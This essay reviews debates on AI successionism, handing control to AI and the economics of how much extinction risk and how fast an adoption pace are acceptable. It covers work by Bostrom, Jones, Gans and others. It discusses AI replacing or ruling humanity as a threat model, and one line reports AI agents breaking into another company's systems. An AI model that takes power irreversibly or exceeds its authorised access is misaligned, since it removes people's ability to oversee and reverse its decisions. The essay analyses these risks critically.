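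In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery says she doesn't need to prove that humans are better to oppose their replacement. She imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become highly intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She considers this quite different from chimpanzees evolving into humans, because the llamas aren't the chimpanzees' descendants. She would prefer a future that belongs to our own descendants even if it came more slowly and contained less total welfare. But if human extinction were nearly inevitable, she thinks it would be worth trying to build a good successor.

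People accept this kind of loyalty within families. A mother who feeds her own child first isn't claiming that her child is worth more than the neighbour's. But it would be wrong for her to take the neighbour's food, and racists appeal to loyalty too, so there must be limits to what loyalty can justify.

The limits depend on whether the AI minds already exist. If people decide never to create a race of happy machines, the decision harms nobody. On a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway, those machines have no claim on us. On an "impersonal" view, which also counts people who might come to exist, their absence is a loss that could outweigh everything humans stand to lose. Philosophers disagree about this for reasons unrelated to AI, and someone can hold the person-affecting view without being prejudiced against machines.

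Loyalty to humans doesn't excuse mistreating conscious AI systems once they exist. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a talk in which Sutton argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. His argument is a good reason not to enslave conscious machines and a reason to hesitate before making them, but it doesn't justify letting them replace humans.

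Successionists may be biased. Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who work on AI while believing it might be disastrous need a way to live with that tension, and that one way is to welcome our replacement. This might explain why the view appeals to them, but it can't show the view is false. Humans also have an obvious motive for concluding that humans should survive.

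### People who haven't agreed

It can be wrong to bring about a better state of affairs. A happier family that would get more out of a house still isn't entitled to evict the people who live there, let alone kill them. Likewise, a future full of flourishing AI minds might be better than one full of humans, but it would still be monstrous to kill eight billion people to bring it about.

In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres claims that practically none of the 8.3 billion people alive want superintelligent AI to take over, and that supporters haven't thought enough about how the transition would happen. The first claim is Torres's assertion, not a poll result, but successionists certainly don't have most people's consent. Even a majority vote wouldn't justify extinction, because the minority would die too.

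Sutton shares some of this concern. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Humanity could in principle disappear voluntarily. If every couple had only one child, the population would halve with each generation, falling from 8.3 billion to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly 900 years. But everybody would have to take part for centuries. If some people chose to have larger families, humanity would survive alongside AI unless somebody stopped them, so complete replacement is unlikely to be voluntary.

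### Becoming the successors ourselves

Some people who expect humans to give way want them to turn into "posthumans" rather than be replaced by AI. Humans might upload their minds to computers, for example, so that the successors would be transformed versions of ourselves. Torres objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term "AI successionism" draws attention away from this group.

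Torres puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this group. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote in 2017 that we could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or find a way to merge with it. More recently he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them".

Transformation is easier to reconcile with consent, since each person could decide whether to upload her mind. She would still be taking a risk, because nobody knows whether the upload would be her or merely a copy that remembered being her. The Nation also asks who would own the computers running the uploaded minds, and whether poor people would get the same chance to merge as billionaires.

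Torres thinks that people who declined to become posthuman would die out anyway, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources. This is a serious danger, but Torres goes too far in treating it as obvious. As Shapiro notes, humans already try to preserve many other species, and posthumans who had once been human might have parents or friends who chose to stay human.

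### Would benevolent rule be acceptable?

Humans might also survive in comfort under AI systems that made all the important decisions. This is known as "handover", and Teslo finds it far more popular in San Francisco than extinction. An employee of a leading AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. The blogger Scott Alexander is more positive. As Teslo reads him, he would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned.

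There is a reasonable case for letting better successors take over. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. AI that was better at carrying out our wishes might even increase our effective control.

Teslo objects that people would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, or how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Sutton would reply that most people have little influence now. Individuals do have little influence, but voters together can remove a government, and they couldn't remove the AI after a permanent handover.

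The case for handover is therefore much stronger if people can reverse it. A patient who follows her doctor's advice on everything can still change doctors. But if she signed away that right for herself and her grandchildren, she would have a legitimate complaint even if the treatment were excellent.

### What the views imply for adoption

In *The future of AI*, Sutton wants people to embrace AI with courage and pride, and opposes centralised control based on fear. That favours fast adoption. But he also wants change to be voluntary, and competition can make that difficult, since a translator whose clients all switch to AI has not chosen to be replaced.

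Barnett's argument also allows adoption, provided humans keep their property and legal rights. It would be prudent to secure those rights early, while employers and governments still need human workers.

People who want a worthy successor have more reason to delay. By their own standards, the worst outcome would be for unfeeling machines to displace us before anyone could tell them from feeling ones, because humanity would be gone and nothing of value would have replaced it. For this reason, some people who accept a posthuman society in principle want a slow and cautious transition while humans work out what they value about themselves. They can accept a hospital's dictation software, but they should object to letting AI systems that nobody has shown to be conscious or good run economies and armies in ways that people can't undo.

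Panickssery and Teslo could also support a good deal of adoption, as long as AI remains a tool people can stop using. In their view, people should refuse when a company or government proposes to make an AI system's decisions final.

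## Do the benefits of AI justify accepting the risk?

Someone can think that replacement would be terrible and still accept some risk of it if AI offers enough in return. One claimed benefit is a much longer life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that AI could raise the life expectancy of people alive today even if it were more likely than not to kill them.

Bostrom disagrees with writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who decline to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. If she refuses surgery, she will probably die within months. The operation might kill her immediately, but it could give her many healthy years. She might do best to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long.

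The calculation takes the person-affecting view, so it counts only people who already exist.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. Suppose launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone. It raises life expectancy if

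(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33%.

More generally, let *m*₀ be the hazard of death per year before the launch and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching immediately is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

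With 60 years left and a life twice as good, for example, the limit rises from 33% to 67%.

Length of life matters far more than its quality in this formula. If people lived for 1,400 years but each year was only a tenth as good as a year now, the limit would still be 71%. Hardly anyone would risk death for such a life, which is a reason to be suspicious of simply adding up years.

### How long to wait

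Launching now or never are not the only options, since researchers may be able to make AI safer. Suppose the risk *P* falls at a continuous rate *λ*. If the launch happens at time *t*, life expectancy is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the length of life afterwards. Differentiating shows that it pays to keep waiting as long as

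*λP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

The left side is how much safer the launch becomes in a year. On the right, *m*₀(1 − *P*) is the chance that someone dies during that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The small term *m*₁ accounts for the year of life people get while waiting.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *λ* is about 0.105. At first the left side is about 0.053 and the right side 0.012, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The two sides become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Launching then gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, even though a fifth of the population dies during the wait. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to about 2%, but more than half of today's population would die first, and life expectancy would be only about 670 years.

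Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times for other cases:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

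Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety research progresses fairly slowly. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, while very slow research usually reduces it too little to make up for the deaths during the wait. With no progress, the condition gives the same 97% limit as before.

### Impatience, quality and caution

People may care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. They may also expect life after superintelligence to be better, or dislike gambling with the life they have. The next table shows how each of these affects the example with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year:

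| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount, life afterwards twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 3% discount, life afterwards ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, some aversion to risk | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting on its own lengthens the wait, because the extra centuries count for less. But it also makes people impatient for a better life, so it can shorten the wait if life after the launch is good enough. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, though, the best wait here would be about 3.6 years, because people would still want the best possible chance of reaching it.

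The last row uses a degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics studies. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. A risk-averse person would therefore wait longer than someone who maximised expected years, but only by about 20 months in this example.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far, safety has improved at a constant rate. Bostrom expects much faster progress just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing about it, and use it to help with their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very slow progress after that.

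A pause late in development would be worth much more than an equally long one now if safety research moves faster once the system exists. If the risk is 20% and falls by 5% a year, a year's delay now lowers it by one percentage point. If the system exists and research cuts the risk by 70% in the first year, the same delay lowers it from 20% to 6%. If progress then slowed to 5% a year, further waiting would reduce life expectancy overall.

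Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the AI system exists, then being ready to pause before deploying it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some of his scenarios, speeding up development is best because it brings the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

Nobody would know the risk exactly at that point, so Bostrom also considers a system whose initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%. The system is tested, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. A system with a 95% risk would pass only one test in twenty, so testing would soon reveal the danger. But a few tests couldn't reliably distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk, because the systems would pass 80% and 90% of the time. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on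 the results.

He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or move development to less scrupulous countries. A government moratorium with an exemption for national security could shift AI from civilian to military projects. An international ban could become permanent, or need oppressive enforcement. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he puts current leads at only a few months, much shorter than most of the waits in the tables. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

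### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, starts from wealth instead of longevity. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion *g* but carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical value for a year of life in the United States is about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, then *δv* is 6%. The gain of 10% is larger, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, *δv* is 12%, and they should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

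As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises. With a 1% risk, they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number *γ*:

- If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today. By then they will have accepted a 33% chance of extinction.
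- If *γ* is 2, there is a ceiling on how well off consumption can make anyone. People should stop after 4.5 years, when they consume 57% more than today, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.
- If *γ* is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% chance.

In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at the moment people adopt AI, which may also reduce deaths from other causes. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. "Lower mortality" means that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

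| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and lower mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lower mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, since buying more adds little to people's happiness. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate. With a 1% death rate, a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of current well-being. If AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, a life is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. That increase alone justifies a risk of up to 25%, before counting any growth.

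Economists commonly assume that *γ* is above 1. Jones finds a value of 1 or less unappealing, since it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that very little risk is tolerable when *γ* is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

Jones says he isn't trying to give a sharp answer about whether to shut down AI, but his results show that the case for accepting a substantial risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth. With *γ* at 2, a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable if AI brings only rapid growth but acceptable if it also halves the death rate.

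His models leave out the possibility of making AI safer, either by delaying it or by spending money on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers that possibility separately. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the original analysis to include pauses. Houlden later found that his code had missed the best policies because of an error, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the first did not.

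### Do people who don't exist yet count?

On the impersonal view, extinction is bad both because it kills people and because it prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom is known partly for defending the importance of this second loss. As he notes in the new paper, his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that time, so it would be worth accepting if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage point.

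The condition for waiting can be adapted to this view by replacing the chance that individuals die during the wait with the chance that humanity dies out for some other reason, such as a nuclear war. If that chance is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), *m*₀ falls from 0.025 to 0.001, and *m*₁ can be zero if superintelligence would remove the danger. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the remaining risk is just under 1% instead of 19%.

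The impersonal view doesn't require people to wait until there is no risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares the danger of deploying superintelligence with the other threats to humanity that it could remove, and was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. He also warns that selfish people who value their own survival have reason to accept even more risk. If such a person controls deployment, better safety techniques might just lead them to deploy earlier.

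Jones finds a more surprising exception when AI also halves the death rate. If his planner gives the future much more weight and *γ* is 2, the acceptable risk then rises from 30% to 91%, whereas for infinite consumption alone it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. The risk rises because longer lives are worth more to a planner who discounts the future less. Once deaths are included, the planner discounts the future by 0.55% a year without AI but by only 0.05% with lower mortality, which makes the future worth about eleven times as much. Fewer deaths also make the population grow faster in this model, but the result doesn't depend on that. In a simpler example, Jones fixes the number of births each year and finds that doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%. Concern for future people is therefore a reason for caution only if they don't need AI to live much longer, and people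 could presumably develop better medicine later without it.

Philosophers disagree about which view is right. A well-known difficulty for the person-affecting view is the "non-identity problem". Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. Not waiting doesn't make the first child worse off, because otherwise she wouldn't exist. The view therefore seems to permit not waiting, which most people find wrong. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* reports that a growing number of philosophers accept this conclusion and that others have developed versions of the view that avoid it, but argues that a related problem remains. On the other side, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* denies that the possibility of extinction means we should judge AI by different standards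 from housing or medical policy.

People could compromise by giving up, say, a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example with the 9.4-year wait, this would let them wait almost 20 years instead, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference, because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum while the risk keeps falling.

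### Would people agree to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom has greatly influenced his views on AI, but he finds this argument for speed abhorrent. One of his objections is that people don't care only about their own well-being. He expects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but anyone who wants to gamble on people's behalf is responsible for finding out what they want.

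Bostrom considers people's concern for others. A grandmother might want to delay the launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have decades left, while they might want to hurry for hers. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of relatives who are alive today, but most people also want there to be later generations and want the world they know to continue, and no opposing wish for the world to end cancels this out.

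Replying to critics online, Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on problems such as nuclear waste than on amenities for the living, and they leave debts to their successors. Few people do give future generations equal weight, but someone can care much more about her own children than about people in the year 3000 and still think it would be a disaster if no one were alive then.

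The calculation also treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 20% of people, although only the first could end humanity. Bostrom says his probability of universal death could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. But launching an AI that was certain to kill 1.7 billion people would be mass murder, even if everyone else lived for 1,400 years. Jones acknowledges that his model also treats the two outcomes as equal, and that many people would be more cautious about extinction than about an equal number of expected deaths.

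The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom replied online that processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate will probably decide the outcome, so the useful question is how people can influence it at the margin. That may be a good prediction, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose the risk.

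Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim to attract attention and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that people should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from the person-affecting view. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that he doesn't endorse that view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one and that it is useful to work out its implications. He also accepted that people may well quote the paper in the way his critics fear. Häggström has been uneasy about an argument for reducing risk too. In 2016 he worried that politicians might act on Bostrom's earlier claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth over a hundred million lives.

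### Who gains, and how much?

Even people who think only of themselves would choose different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about four months for someone with 10 years to live and 14 years for a child with 70 years left. Bostrom argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

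That argument works only if they would receive the treatment. Suppose one person in ten had a life expectancy of 1,400 years and everyone else's stayed at 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the formula would allow a risk of up to 77%. Yet nine people in ten would have risked their lives without gaining anything. Poor people are the least likely to be able to afford the treatment, and governments may have less reason to pay for them if AI has taken over the work that made citizens valuable. An average gain therefore does not show that the gamble is in the interests of the people who need it most.

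The size of the medical gain is also an assumption. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but no one has shown that any technology can stop ageing. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay in the main example would be about 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

Better medicine without superintelligence would also justify a longer wait. If ordinary research, aided by today's kind of AI, halved the death rate, the wait would lengthen from 9.4 to about 15 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. Bostrom doubts that this will happen quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach most of the world. But he agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could delay the best launch date considerably, and he told his critics that progress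 in longevity medicine would be a good way to achieve that delay.

Someone worried about superintelligence therefore has a particular reason to welcome AI that helps find drugs or spot tumours, because the more lives it saves, the fewer people die while superintelligence is delayed. Bostrom and Jones both weigh a technology that could transform medicine or the economy against a chance that it kills everyone. A hospital's dictation software offers far smaller benefits and carries no comparable risk, so their limits of 97% or 4.9% don't apply to it. The more likely harm from such tools is that people gradually lose jobs, skills or influence, which neither Bostrom nor Jones includes in his calculations.

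## How fast should adoption go while its harms are uncertain?

People can adopt AI gradually. A hospital can try it on one ward, and a government can use it to check tax returns without letting it decide asylum claims. If the results are bad, they may be able to stop. So people have to decide how fast to adopt AI as well as whether to, and several economists have modelled that choice.

### Why it can pay to go slowly

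Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have uses that cause serious harm, such as disinformation, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks. They call this outcome a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors can switch back but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even once it was clear that pupils were learning less.

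Waiting has value because people can't get stuck with a technology they haven't adopted, and because they can learn over time whether it is dangerous. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

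A sector should switch once

extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *loss*

where *μ* is the chance that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *loss* is the present value of everything that being stuck would cost. If *μ* is 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, they multiply to 0.5%. A sector that would lose 20 years' output by being stuck should then switch only if the new technology raises its output by more than 10%. After 20 quiet years, a gain of about 4% would be enough for the same loss.

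The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first and the others follow as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and by either 2.6% or 3.8% with the new one. They discount the future by 4% a year and assume that a disaster does yearly damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

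| Years from now | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The more productive technology starts slightly ahead but takes longer to spread everywhere, partly because its capacity for harm grows with its abilities. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Delay also forfeits relatively little of the benefits when they grow so quickly, because most of their value lies far in the future.

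This holds only if the damage would be large. Faster growth is a reason to adopt faster in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output from the new technology. The dates in the table aren't forecasts. The 60-year figure depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate, and as the two rates converge, the recommended level of adoption falls towards zero.

### Why firms would go faster

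A firm weighs the damage it expects to bear, which is often only part of the total. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that a firm bears the square root of the damage, so if the damage is four times output, the firm bears twice its output. With the slower technology, all sectors then adopt after roughly 30 years instead of just over 40, and with the faster one, after about 40 years instead of almost 60.

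Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to adopt. A uniform tax on AI would slow everyone down without changing the order. A tax equal to the expected harm that each sector imposes on others would solve the problem, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler policy of letting the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and making the rest wait until the technology has a better record.

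Firms have a selfish reason to wait. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, points out that a company which builds its systems around today's AI may get little benefit from next year's. If AI is improving quickly, the company may do better to run a cheap pilot now and commit later. But this caution comes from fear of buying something that will soon be out of date, so it won't necessarily slow adoption where the harm to others is greatest. A company that designs its systems so that it can easily swap in newer models has less reason to wait.

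### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and thinks it is often unrealistic for AI. Lab learning works for medicines, which companies can test before they sell them, but many of AI's effects depend on how people react to it. Chatbots might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, or they might give them better ways to learn, and a laboratory test is unlikely to show which. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that a pause to learn therefore makes sense only if people can learn something during the pause.

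A simple case of Gans's model shows how much depends on this. A government is considering whether to use AI to decide welfare claims, and it looks two years ahead. Using AI in every office would save $100 million a year, but there is a 35% chance that the AI has a hidden flaw, which would do $300 million of harm a year at that scale. Both amounts are proportional to the number of offices using AI. If there is a flaw, the government has a 50% chance of noticing it by the end of the first year if half the offices use AI, and is certain to notice it by then if they all do. Offices that adopt AI let their caseworkers go and can't switch back.

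On average, a year of full adoption loses $5 million, since 35% of $300 million is $105 million. The government has three options in the first year:

- If it adopts AI nowhere, it learns nothing, so it has no reason to start in the second year either. It gains and loses nothing.
- If it adopts AI everywhere, it loses an average of $5 million in each year, or $10 million in total.
- If it adopts AI in half the offices, it loses an average of $2.5 million in the first year. There is then a 65% chance that AI is harmless, in which case the government expands and gains $100 million. There is a 17.5% chance that it notices a flaw, stays at half and loses $100 million, and a 17.5% chance that it misses the flaw, expands and loses $200 million. The second year is worth $12.5 million on average, so the total is a gain of $10 million.

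Partial adoption is the best choice because the government usually expands adoption only if AI is safe. The ideal share is about 46%, and anything between roughly 8% and 84% is better than not adopting AI at all. A smaller trial isn't worth running here because it probably wouldn't reveal the flaw.

The best choice changes if we change one assumption at a time (average totals in millions of dollars):

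| Assumption | Adopt nowhere at first | Adopt in half | Adopt everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | **10** | −10 |
| Offices can switch back | 0 | 27.5 | **60** |
| The flaw gives no warning in the first year | **0** | −5 | −10 |
| Only laboratory tests can reveal the flaw, and they catch it half the time | **30** | 10 | −10 |

If offices can switch back, the government should adopt AI everywhere and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If harm would come without warning, the government would learn nothing from partial adoption and should not adopt AI. If laboratory tests can reveal the harms, it should run them before adopting AI, as Acemoglu and Lensman would recommend.

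Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. The government in the example is a pessimist, since it would never adopt AI if it couldn't learn from use. If the chance of a flaw were 30%, it would be an optimist. It would expect to gain $10 million a year from full adoption, so it would adopt AI everywhere if it couldn't learn. When it can learn from use, it would do better to start with half, gaining an average of $30 million instead of $20 million.

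Limiting the harm can also make learning less important. If the government in the original example could cut the harm from $300 million to $200 million a year, adopting everywhere would gain $60 million on average, and adopting in half would gain about $54 million.

The example assumes that a trial in 10% of offices has only a 10% chance of revealing the flaw, but a well-designed trial might have a much higher chance. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider tests before release. In Gans's terms, these need almost no adoption. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* also recommends small experiments over a pause in development, while people can still limit the damage.

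### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators may not know how a harm will become apparent, and the companies they regulate often know more than they do. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works reasonably well despite these gaps in knowledge. In their model, a firm learns both by expanding its use of a technology and by waiting, but it can't reverse an expansion. The firm is also more eager to expand than society would like, because it escapes some of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains.

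They propose a cap on how far the firm may expand at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays nothing. Suppose a private company runs the welfare offices and bears only half of any harm. It would expect to gain $47.5 million a year from full adoption, so it would put AI in every office immediately, although society would lose on average. A regulator could limit it to half the offices in the first year, then lift the limit if no flaw appeared and keep it if one did.

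The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, however the firm learns and however eager it is to expand. A firm that expands up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. If an eager firm stays below the cap, it must have seen a warning sign or think it worth waiting for more information, and society benefits from its caution too.

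They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to change later. Firms can therefore trust the regulator to keep to it without relying on a promise. Slower expansion also leaves time to pass laws or make the technology safer, and the result still holds when they include this benefit in the model.

The proof doesn't cover firms that hold back for bad reasons. A company might delay a useful medical system to protect sales of its older one, and a speed limit wouldn't prevent that. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Even measuring the speed of adoption is difficult, since two offices with the same software may rely on it to very different degrees.

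In June 2026 they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether or not that harm was significant, a regulator with an adaptive limit could have refused to raise the limit until someone understood what had gone wrong.

### Which harms show in time

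Some harms of AI appear soon after people start using it. If a system wrongly rejects welfare claims, people will complain, and if an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company may notice. Job losses show up in employment figures, even if economists disagree about the cause. A gradual rollout is likely to give useful warnings of harms like these.

The loss of skills is harder to see, because the work still gets done as long as the AI functions. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes the benefit to someone who hands work to AI as

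*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *n* is the number of users, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* measures the advantage of using the same tools as everyone else. As more people delegate, errors that nobody catches can accumulate and lower the quality, while people lose the ability to judge it. But *rn* keeps growing, so each person may still prefer to carry on.

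This weakens Gans's case for learning through use. He assumes that wider adoption makes a warning more likely, but a warning could become less likely beyond some point if adoption also leaves fewer people able to recognise a mistake. That is a reason to keep AI out of some offices even if the early results are good. Those offices would show how well people do without AI, and their staff could teach others if it had to be withdrawn.

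Lost skills may also be slow to return. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that delegates a skill for ten years needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it. This is only a prediction so far, and it is hard to believe for skills people can still learn from books. But a hospital would be in trouble even if recovery took five years. A fairly modest precaution is to do a fifth of tasks without AI, the equivalent of one day a week. In the same model, when AI is very capable, this preserves 92% more ability than having no such rule.

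Individual users have little reason to take such precautions. *The AI Skill Trap* describes how people's use of AI gradually lowers the quality of data without harming any single user, so people use AI more than is good for society.

Citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes or labour may not find out how much political influence they have lost until they strike and nothing happens. The closest match in the table is the row with no warning, which doesn't always favour caution. When a harm gives no sign until it is too late, the decision depends entirely on the initial guess. In this case, it is best not to adopt AI at all if the chance of a flaw is 35%, but to adopt it everywhere if the chance is 30%.

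### Which uses can be undone

A firm that pays monthly for an AI writing tool can easily stop using it if its staff can still write without it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between having the right to withdraw a task from AI and being able to do so in practice. An organisation may have full legal authority over an AI system and physical access to its off switch, but have no replacement for the system. Keeping backup systems and experienced staff, and practising the changeover, all make it easier to stop.

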